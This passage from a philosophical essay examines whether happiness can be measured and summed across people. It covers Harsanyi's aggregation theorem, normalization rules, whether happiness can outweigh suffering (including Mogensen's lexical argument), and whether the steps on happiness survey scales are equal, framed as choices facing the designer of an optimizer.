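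Equal steps in utility may not be equal steps in feeling either. Suppose that on a true scale of feeling, the migraine is at 0, work at 36, home at 64 and the day with friends at 100. Ann dislikes risk and judges gambles by the average square root of the feelings they might bring. The square roots are 0, 6, 8 and 10, so she will exchange the day at home for an 80% chance of seeing her friends and the day at work for a 60% chance, as before. Her utility rises by 0.2 from work to home and by 0.2 from home to friends, but her feelings rise by 28 points and then by 36. A risk-neutral person whose feelings were at 0, 60, 80 and 100 would make all the same choices, so we can't tell from gambles alone how strongly people feel and how cautious they are.

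### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used this kind of utility to argue that the overall good is a sum across people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises of his *aggregation theorem*, which applies to a fixed population:

- The ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
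- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This premise is called *ex ante Pareto*.

From these premises, it follows that the overall good is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a derivation for two people. Put each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. On the overall scale, let 0 mean that both people get their worst outcome and 1 that both get their best. Now take an outcome that gives Ann a utility of a and Ben a utility of b, and compare two coin tosses:

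- **Together:** heads gives Ann a and Ben b, and tails gives both of them their worst outcome.
- **Apart:** heads gives Ann a and Ben his worst outcome, and tails gives Ann her worst outcome and Ben b.

In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of utility a or her worst outcome, and Ben has an even chance of utility b or his worst. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them and, by ex ante Pareto, equally good overall. So giving Ann a and Ben b is worth as much as giving Ann a alone plus giving Ben b alone. Let w be the overall value of giving Ann her best outcome and Ben his worst, and v the value of the reverse. Utility a is as good for Ann as a probability a of her best outcome, so giving it to her alone is worth wa. Likewise, giving Ben b alone is worth vb, so the total is wa + vb.

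The premises don't have to hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that violates the Pareto condition only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

But the premises don't determine how large w and v are. If the scores in options A and B are utilities of this kind, A is better under some weights and B under others, and both verdicts are consistent with the theorem. We can write the result as an unweighted sum, but only by choosing units for Ann's and Ben's utilities that already include the weights.

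Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial planner has to act as if they could compare people's utilities, just as a rational person has to act as if they had assigned a probability to every hypothesis. An optimizer that satisfies his premises will therefore trade Ann's utility against Ben's at a fixed rate, even if its designer never thought about the rate, but this is not evidence that the rate is correct.

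One way to fix the weights is to require impartiality, so that swapping Ann's and Ben's levels of wellbeing should leave the outcome equally good. To apply this, the optimizer must already know when Ann and Ben are at the same level. Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of becoming Ann or Ben, including their tastes. The observer would have to weigh a bad day as Ann against a good day as Ben, and Robbins said nobody could test that comparison.

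### Does the sum add up feelings?

The economist Amartya Sen had a different objection, that the theorem is "primarily a representation theorem" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2016). It shows that a ranking can be written as a sum, but not that the numbers in the sum measure wellbeing. If Ann's and Ben's utilities are the square roots of their feelings and count equally, Harsanyi's sum favours option B, although A contains more feeling. A rule like this, which gives more weight to the same gain when it goes to someone worse off, is called *prioritarian*.

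Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but point out that the theorem still links attitudes toward risk with attitudes toward inequality. An optimizer that uses square roots when it gambles with Ann's feelings must also use them when it trades her feelings against Ben's. Simply adding up feelings requires *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, that a gamble is exactly as good for someone as the average wellbeing it offers. This implies that keeping a moderate amount of wellbeing is no better than an even chance of doubling it or losing it all, and many people would disagree.

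They suggest an indirect defence of risk neutrality. Given impartiality, the theorem requires everyone to take the same attitude to risks to their wellbeing. If there has to be a single attitude, neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. But symmetry is a weak reason to expose Ann to gambles she would refuse. The requirement that everyone share one attitude is also surprising enough that one might reject one of the theorem's premises instead.

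Greaves has a stronger reply. She argues that before decision theory, the word "wellbeing" left it vague how large one difference in wellbeing was compared with another, just as "twice as big" could refer to a box's sides, faces or volume. Harsanyi could therefore make the word precise by using utilities from gambles, and there was no other exact quantity that he had failed to measure.

This defence works well for wellbeing in general but less well for pleasure and pain. If durations or just-perceivable steps measure how strongly people feel, then strength of feeling is independent of choices between gambles, and people's attitudes to risk may distort a scale derived from those choices. If nothing else measures strength of feeling, an optimizer can use the scale derived from gambles, but that scale is then its designer's choice. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of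 Utilitarianism*, considers a related defence by John Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark grants that they noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds their proposal normatively inadequate.

Even a complete answer to Sen would not settle how much weight to give each person. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, and sets the problem aside.

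### What each kind of comparison permits

Sen started with what a planner knows about people's utilities and asked which rules use only that information. Like Stevens, he described the information by which changes to the numbers preserve it. Mongin (1994) later proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem within Sen's framework, so that it could be compared with other arguments for adding up utilities.

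The table applies to rules that respect unanimous preferences, treat people alike and satisfy *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities under those two.

| What the planner can compare | Changes that lose no information | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking only | A separate order-preserving change for each person | None |
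| Each person's own steps | au + b, with a separate a and b for each person | None |
| Levels between people | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Ranking by the worst-off person, or by another fixed position |
| Steps between people | au + b, with the same a for everyone | The sum |
| Steps and levels between people | au + b, with the same a and b for everyone | The average, adjusted for inequality |

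Planners who can compare both steps and levels have more rules to choose from. One such rule takes the average score and subtracts a fraction γ of the gap between the average and the lowest score. Option A has an average of 5.5 and a lowest score of 2, so it scores 5.5 − 3.5γ, while B scores 5. The optimizer chooses B if γ is above one seventh, and someone would have to choose γ even if both people were measured perfectly.

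According to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, as Hall and colleagues state it, if there are at least three options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a social ranking and satisfies unanimity and independence must let one person's preferences always decide. Arrow used only rankings because he thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024).

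The second row is no better, even though cardinal utilities contain more information than rankings, because independence limits what the planner can use. To rank A against B, the planner may use only Ann's utilities of 2 and 5 and Ben's of 9 and 5. Changing the zero and unit of Ann's scale can turn her 2 and 5 into 0 and 100, or into 4.99 and 5, and without comparisons between people all these pairs mean the same thing: Ann prefers B. A cardinal scale adds information such as "the step from 2 to 5 is three times the step from 5 to 6", but that involves a third option, which the planner may not consider under independence. The planner is left with only rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

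One solution is to give up independence and measure each person against fixed reference points. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) does this for households whose solar panels produce more power than the grid can take. Its rule moves every household the same fraction of the way from a guaranteed fallback to the best outcome it could get.

Suppose two households could each generate 10 kW. One uses 2 kW itself, the other uses 8 kW, and the grid can take a net 2 kW from the pair, so they may generate 12 kW in total. If the fallback is no generation at all, each may generate 6 kW. If the fallback is generating enough to cover the household's own use, the limits become 3.6 kW and 8.4 kW. Both cases use the same rule, so who gives up more depends on the choice of fallback.

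### Fixing the unit by rule

The same idea can supply a common unit for adding up people's scores. *Equal range*, also known as relative utilitarianism, gives each person's worst option a 0 and their best a 1. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) starts from Harsanyi's theorem and adds axioms that lead to this choice of weights. *Equal variance* takes every option into account, not just the best and worst. It sets each person's average to 0 and rescales their scores so that the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the same for everyone.

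These rules can disagree. Suppose the optimizer has two further options, C and D.

| Option | Ann's score | Ben's score | Equal range | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 1.60 = 0.60 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1.07 = −0.07 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

Scaling Ann's and Ben's scores to have equal range favors B, but scaling them to have equal variance favors A. B comes out ahead if one of Ann's points is worth more than 1.33 of Ben's, and A does if it is worth less. Ann's scores span 3 points and Ben's span 5, so equal range makes one of her points worth 1.67 of his. Equal variance makes it worth only 1.25, because her scores are all at the ends of her range, while two of Ben's are near the middle of his.

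C is as good as B for Ann and worse for Ben, and D is as good as A for Ann and worse for Ben, so neither is worth choosing. Yet if the optimizer removed both, A and B would tie under either rule. Anyone who controls the list of options could exploit this by adding an option that nobody wants.

A designer could avoid the problem by normalizing over every life a person might lead instead of over the options at hand. That requires a list of possible lives, and it treats the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone. If Ann's feelings really vary half as widely as Ben's, this method gives each unit of her feeling twice the weight of his. A defender can respond that it gives everyone an equal say, which is a respectable reason of fairness, but Edgeworth, who wanted to give more to people with a greater capacity for pleasure, would have rejected it.

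*Quantifying Inefficiency* also derives a single set of weights, using only people's preferences over gambles. Several sets of axioms can each produce a unique answer, so uniqueness alone doesn't show that the weights match what people feel.

### A shared change as the unit

Caradonna and Raines offer the most general account of where a common unit could come from. Their unit can be any adjustable change to the state of society, not just an amount of a physical good. They write the change as φₜ, where t is its amount. A change of zero must leave everything as it was, and a change of t followed by a change of s must be the same as a single change of t + s. The change is a common unit if, for every person and every state x, it adds t to the person's utility u, so that u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t.

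This approach starts only from rankings. A change can serve as Ann's unit if she always prefers more of it, and if adding the same amount to two states never reverses her preference between them. Her utilities are then fixed except for an added constant, so she has a unit but no meaningful zero. If the same change also works for Ben, the planner can use it to compare changes in his utility with changes in hers. A planner who uses only those comparisons and otherwise satisfies Arrow-style conditions, including equal treatment, must add up the utilities. Sen's framework assumed such comparisons were available.

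A society has no such unit if it reaches a state from which no change would please everybody, because nothing could then serve as a benefit to all. Other societies have many such units. Suppose that a single draw decides whether Ann and Ben each receive nothing, £50 or £100. On scales from 0 to 1, £50 has a utility of 0.8 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben.

The planner could use as the unit a rise of one percentage point in the chance of £100, with an equal fall in the chance of nothing. That rise is worth 0.01 to both Ann and Ben, so their utilities already share a unit, and the result is equal range. The planner could instead use the same rise in the chance of £50. That is worth 0.008 to Ann and 0.005 to Ben, so the planner must multiply her utilities by 1.25 and his by 2 to make the two equal.

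The planner must now choose between £50 each for certain and a 63% chance of £100 each. If the chance of £100 is the unit, the certain £50 scores higher, by 1.3 to 1.26. If the chance of £50 is the unit, the gamble scores higher, by 2.05 to 2, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's weighted sums, equal range and Nash's product rule, which multiplies people's gains, all amount to adding up utilities in different units of this kind. When preferences over gambles are varied enough, the only other possibilities are mixtures of these. This narrows the options considerably and makes the case for including utilities from gambles in the sum stronger than their critics allowed.

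It also shows that some sums have no common unit. In one of their examples, two tax reforms raise the same revenue from three households. If welfare is measured by proportional increases in everything a household consumes, the total falls by 0.65 under one reform and 0.88 under the other. Economists often use a different measure, the money each household would need at fixed prices to be as well off. On that measure the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, which reverses the ranking, but no change shared by the households could serve as the unit for those amounts.

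The remaining value judgement is which change to count as an equal benefit to everyone. Ann's and Ben's preferences rule out some changes, but don't determine whether to use a better chance of £50 or a better chance of £100. An optimizer of happiness needs a change that makes both of them happier by the same amount, and finding one requires evidence about how they feel.

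## The case that happiness cannot always make up for suffering

Even a common unit of happiness might be no help in weighing Ben's happiness against Ann's suffering. Philosophers who doubt that happiness can always make up for suffering make at least four different claims:

- There is no fact about when an amount of happiness equals an amount of suffering.
- Happiness and suffering are separate values, and one doesn't cancel the other.
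- Suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, at some finite rate.
- No amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering.

Not all of these views are compatible. For example, someone who thinks suffering counts double must believe that an amount of suffering can equal an amount of happiness before any weighting.

### Equal amounts and extra weight

Knutsson doubts that happiness and suffering fit on a single scale, and he compares them with other goods and bads. Close relationships are good for a person and being deceived is bad, but it hardly makes sense to call one five times as great as the other. Happiness and suffering may be like that, even if one pain can be twice as great as another. A brain scanner would help no more than Robbins's blood test, because its designers would first have to decide how much happiness in Ben's brain matches a given amount of suffering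 in Ann's.

Ann's trade of a minute of toothache for four minutes of her song may only seem to be an answer. Knutsson agrees with the philosopher James Griffin that judging the amounts equal may be no different from being indifferent to having both. If so, her trade would reflect how bad she finds the toothache compared with how good she finds the song, and there would be no separate amount for her to judge correctly or incorrectly.

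In a separate essay, Knutsson (2016) asks what it means to give suffering extra weight. Suppose three people compare a depressed person on the verge of suicide with a researcher who has just made the discovery she worked for all her life. An optimist puts the depression at −10 and the joy at 10. A pessimist also puts the depression at −10 but puts the joy at only 2, and thinks it would take a heroin rush, or more happiness than any human has felt, to reach 10. A second pessimist accepts the optimist's numbers but multiplies suffering by five. Both pessimists think it takes five such joys to make up for the depression, so they rank every combination of these two states the same way. Unless the joy has a size that doesn't depend on how people value it, "the joy is smaller" and "the suffering weighs more" describe the same ranking.

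Jamie Mayerfeld and Torbjörn Tännsjö both believe in such a prior unit. They think happiness and suffering lie on one ratio scale, so they can disagree about how much weight each should get. Mayerfeld gives more weight to suffering, while Tännsjö weights the two equally. Toby Ord has objected that giving suffering extra weight seems incoherent because no obvious unit covers both. Knutsson replies that equal weight requires a common unit too. He is right, so adding happiness and suffering one for one is no more neutral than counting suffering double.

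The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Compensation Question* describes a case that Mayerfeld uses. Suppose hospitals could take the resources they spend on anaesthesia for surgery patients and spend them instead on a drug that makes happy people happier, with pleasure as intense as the pain the anaesthesia prevents. Most people would probably choose the anaesthesia. But a reader who can't picture a pleasure as intense as the pain of surgery may be imagining a milder one. The choice also doesn't show how much pleasure, if any, would make up for the pain, because someone who counts suffering double and someone who would never trade it for pleasure would both choose the anaesthesia.

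Even a fixed rate that counts suffering more than happiness could mean two things. Suffering might be worse for Ann than an equal amount of happiness is good for her. Or the two might matter equally to how well her life goes, while her suffering matters more to the value of the world. Woodard (2022), in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, considers both possibilities and the difficulty of assessing them. If suffering is worse for Ann, an optimizer should refuse some trades of pain for pleasure on her behalf. If it is worse only for the world, the optimizer would refuse some trades that are good for Ann and harm nobody else.

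### Values that do not cancel

Wolf (2004), in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, accepts that happiness is good and suffering is bad, but rejects *commensurabilism*, his name for the assumption that the two can offset each other in one total. He imagines six billion people who are miserable through no fault of their own. One policy would give them all good lives, and another would leave them as they are but add many new, blissfully happy people. If miserable lives are valued at −5, good lives at 5 and blissful lives at 8, adding more than 7.5 billion people produces the higher total. Wolf's *Misery Principle* rules this out because it requires us to help miserable people rather than try to counterbalance their misery by creating happy people.

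The example is persuasive, but it also compares existing people with people who don't exist yet. Someone who thinks we owe more to existing people would help the six billion even if happiness could fully make up for suffering.

Wolf also thinks we have an obligation to reduce misery, though other moral reasons can override it, while making well-off people happier is good but optional. He ranks outcomes first by how much ill-being they contain, and considers wellbeing only to break ties. He draws on Karl Popper, who wrote that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal" and that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier.

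This order doesn't follow from the claim that the values are separate. Simmons (1986), in *The Quantification of 'Happiness' in Utilitarianism*, also argues that pleasure and suffering can't share a scale, but he would weigh them against each other when they conflict, as people weigh suffering against injustice. Wolf admits a drawback of his order, which is that no world ranks above an empty one in the first sort. He relies on other moral principles, such as the prohibition on murder, to stop anyone from acting on that ranking. An optimizer would have no such principles unless its designer included them.

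Strict priority for suffering is also hard to accept when the suffering is mild. Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering*, discusses a case in which everyone's wellbeing is roughly neutral, and a brief, mild pain for one person would make everyone else blissful. He replies that people who are "muddling on" sound troubled, and that the case is weaker if we imagine them perfectly at ease. That does weaken it, but a whole population's bliss is still a lot to give up to spare one person a moment's discomfort.

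On a less demanding view, which Vinding attributes to Richard Ryder and Stevan Harnad, a person's pleasure can make up for her own pain but not for anyone else's. An optimizer could then let Ann endure a cold climb up a mountain because she would enjoy the view, but not because Ben would enjoy her photographs.

### Mogensen's argument

Someone who thinks that pleasure can make up for a headache may still doubt that it can make up for torture. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) uses five premises about populations to derive the conclusion that some lives contain so much suffering that adding even one makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives are added with it or how good they are. This is a form of *lexical priority*, a ranking in which no amount of one thing can make up for any amount, or for a large enough amount, of another. The name comes from dictionary order, in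 which the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters match.

- **Completeness** and **transitivity:** the same two conditions that expected utility theory puts on Ann's ranking of gambles, here applied to populations.
- **Separability:** adding the same people to two populations doesn't change which is better.
- **Denial of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion:** some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
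- **Always outweighable:** adding good lives, however many, makes the world worse if enough bad lives come with them, even if each bad life is only just not worth living.

According to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, a large enough population of slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony. This follows from simply adding up the value of every life. If a life of agony is worth −1,000 and a slightly bad life −0.001, then ten thousand trillion slightly bad lives are as bad as the ten billion lives of agony, and any larger number is worse.

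Mogensen first shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If it weren't, then by completeness it would be at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, say a thousand. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would then be at least as good as two thousand slightly bad ones, and so on. Any number of tortured lives would therefore be at least as good as some number of slightly bad ones, which contradicts the denial of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.

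Adding any group of good lives to the world makes it worse if we also add enough slightly bad lives. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so adding the good lives with the tortured life instead would make the world even worse. Therefore no group of good lives can make up for one tortured life.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin reject transitivity. Mogensen can't take that response seriously. An optimizer also needs transitivity, because if X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, no option scores highest. Average utilitarians reject separability, and so do Ng and Hurka in theories that value extra people less as the population grows. Parfit objected to such views because research on ancient Egypt shouldn't affect whether we have children.

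Parfit and Ruth Chang reject completeness because they think two populations may not be equally good even when neither is better. Mogensen finds this plausible but thinks it helps little. Without completeness, the other premises still imply that some number of tortured lives is too many for any number of good lives to make up for. Even if that number is ten billion, it is tiny compared with the 10²⁸ future people expected on one estimate.

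Total utilitarians accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson can't see why anyone finds it repugnant. The remaining premise is that enough slightly bad lives outweigh any good ones, which defenders of *lexical total utilitarianism* reject. They give each life two numbers, one for deep matters such as autonomy or meaning and one for lesser goods and bads. They add up each number across people, and compare the second totals only if the first ones tie. So no number of slightly bad lives at (0, −1) can outweigh one life at (1, 0). But under this view, the people who suffer most get no special priority. If a tortured life is at (−5, 0), six lives at (1, 0) make up for it.

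Mogensen thinks that whether the world is good overall may depend on this premise. About 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, along with far more ants and fish, and their lives may be slightly bad. If enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any good lives, these animals' lives could outweigh everything good in human life.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion of his argument. He thinks its biggest problem is that it seems to favour human extinction, since some future life will very probably be bad enough that happiness couldn't make up for it. Magnus Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”* that this doesn't follow. The conclusion compares terrible lives only with good ones, so someone can accept it and still think that killing, early death and thwarted wishes are bad enough to make extinction worse. Humanity might also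 reduce suffering, for example among wild animals. Vinding also questions whether extinction would be bad at all if it happened because everyone chose not to have children. He is right that the conclusion alone doesn't favour extinction, and Mogensen agrees that a ranking of populations doesn't by itself tell anyone what to do, but this is less reassuring if an optimizer has no values besides that ranking.

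Mogensen and Vinding also disagree about Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one locked-up child. Many readers side with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen suspects these readers are troubled by the city's use of the child. When he instead imagines a child in a distant country, whose rescue would happen to destroy the city's joy, he no longer feels that her suffering outweighs that joy. Vinding answers that the child's misery is far from the worst there is, so there could still be much worse suffering that no amount of happiness can make up for.

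### What a single number can represent

Suppose an outcome contains an amount s of extreme suffering and an amount h of everything else that matters. Under a strict lexical order, less s is always better, and h counts only when two outcomes have the same s. If s can take any value on a continuous scale, no scoring rule that gives each outcome a single real number can represent this order.

To see why, suppose such a number existed. At every level of s, an outcome with h = 1 must score higher than one with h = 0, so there is a gap between their scores. The gaps for different levels of s can't overlap, because every outcome with less s scores above every outcome with more. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every level of s would need its own fraction. That is impossible because a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions.

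*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses a theorem that Hausner proved in 1954 to replace the single number with a list. If a ranking of gambles satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, we can represent it by a list of expected utilities, using each later utility only to break ties in the earlier ones. A designer could give an optimizer such a list, but couldn't compress it into one reward.

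An optimizer with this list would give up any amount of happiness to avoid the tiniest risk of extreme suffering. Suppose one option gives ten billion people wonderful lives but carries a one-in-a-trillion chance that someone is tortured, and another gives them nothing but carries no such chance. The optimizer picks the second. Almost every action slightly changes the probability of extreme suffering, for example by putting another car on the road, so options would hardly ever tie exactly on that risk, and happiness would hardly ever affect a choice. Mistakes near a tie would also no longer be minor, because an error in the fifteenth decimal place of a risk could lead the optimizer to sacrifice any amount of happiness.

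Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that lexical theories are in danger of becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when applied to choices involving risk. Ignoring small risks doesn't solve the problem. If an optimizer ignored any risk of torture below one in a million, it could take a million independent risks just below that level, and the chance of at least one case of torture would be about 63%.

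A defender can answer that if ten billion people each face a one-in-a-billion risk of torture, we should expect about ten victims, and they matter as much as any others. That is a good reason to take small risks seriously, but it doesn't show that they should override everything else. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can still give satisfactory guidance. In Jacob Nebel's version of lexical total utilitarianism, a trivial advantage on the first number does not override a large disadvantage on the second. But it leaves such pairs of options unranked, so an optimizer would need another rule to choose between them.

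Capping the value of happiness also sets a limit on what happiness can outweigh, and it needs only one number. Let H be total happiness, S total suffering, and the value of an outcome

V = 100H / (H + 100) − S.

The first term never reaches 100, so no amount of happiness makes up for suffering of 100 or more. Smaller amounts can be offset, but the happiness needed rises steeply: 100 units for suffering of 50, 900 for 90 and 9,900 for 99. Tiny risks no longer dominate, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of suffering of 1,000 lowers expected value by only 1, which about one unit of happiness offsets. *Negative Utility Monsters* cites Parfit's view that capping the badness of aggregate suffering isn't plausible, which is a reason to leave suffering without a cap of its own.

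The cap has to apply to total happiness, because if it applied to each person separately, enough happy people could still outweigh any suffering. But a cap on the total violates separability. If other people already have a total of 9,900 units of happiness, all further happiness can add at most 1 unit to the value of the world. No holiday could then justify giving Ann a vaccination that causes her 2 units of suffering, although a holiday worth 3 units would justify it if nobody else were happy.

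### A series of slightly milder pains

A year of slightly milder torment for a thousand people seems worse than a year of torture for one person. A year of still slightly milder pain for a million people seems worse again. After enough steps the pain is only a mild headache, and if every step makes things worse, transitivity implies that some vast number of headaches is worse than the torture. Anyone who thinks that torture has lexical priority over headaches must say that at some step, a barely noticeable difference in pain matters more than any increase in the number of people suffering.

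Alexander's *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* focuses on that step. If the line applies to each person's suffering, the optimizer should spare one person suffering just over it, even if any number of people then suffer just below it. If the line applies to total suffering instead, many small pains can add up to it, and avoiding the last one would matter more than any amount of joy, though it may be no worse than stepping on a Lego brick. The capped formula has this second consequence. It allows enough headaches to be worse than torture, but if each headache counts as 1, no amount of happiness can make up for a hundred of them.

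The same kind of series threatens Mogensen's argument, because small improvements lead from a tortured life to one that is only slightly too bad to be worth living. Anyone who thinks each step makes things worse if enough people are added has to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion and reject Mogensen's premise that it is false.

A commenter on Alexander's essay replies that extreme suffering might become milder at every step without ceasing to be extreme, just as subtracting 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on from 1 never gets down to 0.2. This works for a carefully chosen series, but scalding water that cools by a tenth of a degree at a time will be pleasantly warm after a few hundred steps. If the scald was extreme suffering, it stopped being extreme at one of those steps.

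Other defenders can accept a threshold and look for a place to put it that isn't arbitrary. Vinding points to suffering that people find unbearable and impossible to outweigh while they are experiencing it. Putting the threshold there would at least respect the judgement of the person in pain. But two people who feel the same suffering might judge it differently, and someone in agony may be unable to imagine what great happiness is like.

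Another reply is that "extreme" is a vague word, like "tall". Taking a millimetre off a tall person's height never seems to make them short, but taking off enough millimetres does. Similarly, torture is clearly extreme and a headache clearly isn't, but there may be no fact about exactly which step in the series takes us from extreme suffering to suffering that isn't extreme. The series can then fail even though nobody can identify the step where it fails.

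That is a reasonable position for a person to hold, but the designer of an optimizer must draw the line somewhere. Leaving the optimizer uncertain where the line is would make things worse. If it assigned even a one-in-a-million chance to a broken leg counting as extreme suffering, and treated that chance like any other risk, it would prioritize preventing one broken leg over any amount of happiness.

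## Are the steps on a happiness scale equal?

Taking the square root of Ann's and Ben's scores changed the winner from option A to option B. Economists disagree about whether the evidence shows that the steps in people's answers are that unequal.

### How relabelling can reverse a result

The General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' attitudes since 1972, asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Researchers often code the answers as 3, 2 and 1 and take averages. Suppose all ten people in one group are pretty happy, while in another group six are very happy and four are not too happy. The first group averages 2 and the second 2.2. But if the step from pretty happy to very happy is only half as large as the step from not too happy to pretty happy, the codes should be 2.5, 2 and 1. The same answers then give the second group an average of 1.9, so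 the first group comes out happier.

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2016) argue that almost every comparison of average happiness is open to this kind of reversal. If happiness is only ordinal, even perfectly accurate reports would have this problem. The argument also applies if happiness has a true scale that nobody knows, but then evidence about how people use numbers can help to find it. In a companion paper with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) retested nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and found rescalings that reversed them, though some findings required a far more lopsided scale than others.

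Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, worked out when relabelling can't reverse a result. Take each boundary between neighbouring answers and find the share of people below it. If a change lowers that share at every boundary, it raises average happiness under any labels that keep the order. This follows from

change in average = −Σ (size of step k) × (change in share below step k),

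because the steps are always positive. In the ten-person groups, moving from the first group to the second raises the share below the lower step from 0 to 40%, and cuts the share below the upper step from 100% to 40%. The changes go in opposite directions, so the result depends on the sizes of the steps.

The same thing happens with the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that average happiness in the United States hasn't risen with national income. Between 1973 and 2006, as income per head grew, the shares of people who were "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell. If "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" are labelled 1, 2 and 3, average happiness falls slightly as income rises. Kaiser and Vendrik calculate that labels of 1, 2 and 2.47 would remove the fall, and they accept that such a scale may be plausible. But even if "very happy" counted for no more than "pretty happy",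 the resulting rise would be too small to distinguish from chance.

Bond and Lang go further by pointing out that each answer covers a range of feelings. One of their examples compares two groups, here called North and South. In North, 20% are not too happy, 60% are pretty happy and 20% are very happy. In South, the shares are 19%, 53% and 28%. South has fewer people in the lowest category and more in the highest, so North can't have the higher average under any numbering that gives happier answers higher numbers.

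Suppose feelings in each group follow a bell curve, and put the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1. Fitting the shares gives North a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, and South a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. South is happier on average but more spread out, so its unhappiest 13% are worse off than North's. A scale that stretches the lower end enough therefore gives North the higher average. For example, replacing each level of happiness h with −exp(−ch), which keeps the order, puts North ahead when c is above about 1.75. At that threshold, the distribution of happiness is slightly less lopsided than that of US incomes, and its long tail is at the low end instead of the high end.

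This reversal depends on how miserable South's unhappiest people are, which is inferred only from the assumed bell curve. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative when relabelling alone can't produce them. Bond and Lang can reply that researchers who use the standard statistical model for ordered answers have already assumed bell curves. That is a fair criticism of those researchers, but it gives anyone who hasn't made that assumption little reason to doubt that South is happier.

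Liu and Netzer proposed in 2023 using response times to get better evidence about where people's feelings fall within the range each answer covers, as Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) explain in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are further from the boundary between two answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur also measured life satisfaction on both a numbered scale and a continuous one, and got nearly identical estimates of what affects it. The range of feelings each answer covers therefore seems a smaller problem than the size of the steps between answers.

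### How uneven are people's scales?

Kaiser and Lepinteur use a number, C, to measure how far a scale departs from equal steps. They scale the gaps between neighbouring answers to add up to 1, then divide the standard deviation of the gaps by the largest value it could have, which is 0.3 for the ten gaps on a scale from 0 to 10. C is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when one gap takes up the whole scale. Taking square roots, which reversed the choice between options A and B, gives a C of about 0.25.

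A milder change would also do it. For a scale from 0 to 10, Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula for the smallest C at which an effect disappears is

C* = |β| / (10√(9V)),

provided every gap stays positive. Here β is the effect on the average score, and V is the variance, across the ten boundaries, of the effect on the share of people below each one. Moving from B to A raises Ann's and Ben's average by 0.5, and V is 0.1725, so C* is only 0.04. At that point the steps between 2 and 5 are 16% longer than they would be on an even scale, and the steps between 5 and 9 are 13% shorter.

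Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people online in April 2026, 578 in the US and 549 in the UK, to find out how people use the scale. Respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then saw a line with a slider for each answer. The two ends were fixed, and respondents moved the other sliders until the distances between answers matched how they had understood the scale. The sliders started in random positions so that respondents who left them alone wouldn't appear to have chosen equal spacing. The researchers first asked respondents to make the gap between 3 and 4 larger than the gap between 7 and 8, to check that they understood the task.

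The preferred estimate covers the 883 people who passed this check and an attention check. It treats people as using exactly equal steps if they set their sliders nearly evenly and confirmed that they meant equal steps. It also corrects for people who stopped moving the sliders before reaching the positions they wanted. The average C was 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187). About 36% of respondents said they wanted equal steps, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and few were above 0.5.

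Kaiser and Lepinteur call this departure from equal steps mild, which it is compared with the maximum C of 1. But sliders in random positions have an average C of only about 0.3, so the average respondent was more than halfway from even spacing to random spacing. Some of the unevenness probably comes from imprecise slider placement. C can't fall below zero, so when someone who means to use equal steps places a slider slightly too far in either direction, C usually rises. An average C above zero is therefore weak evidence that people have unequal steps in mind.

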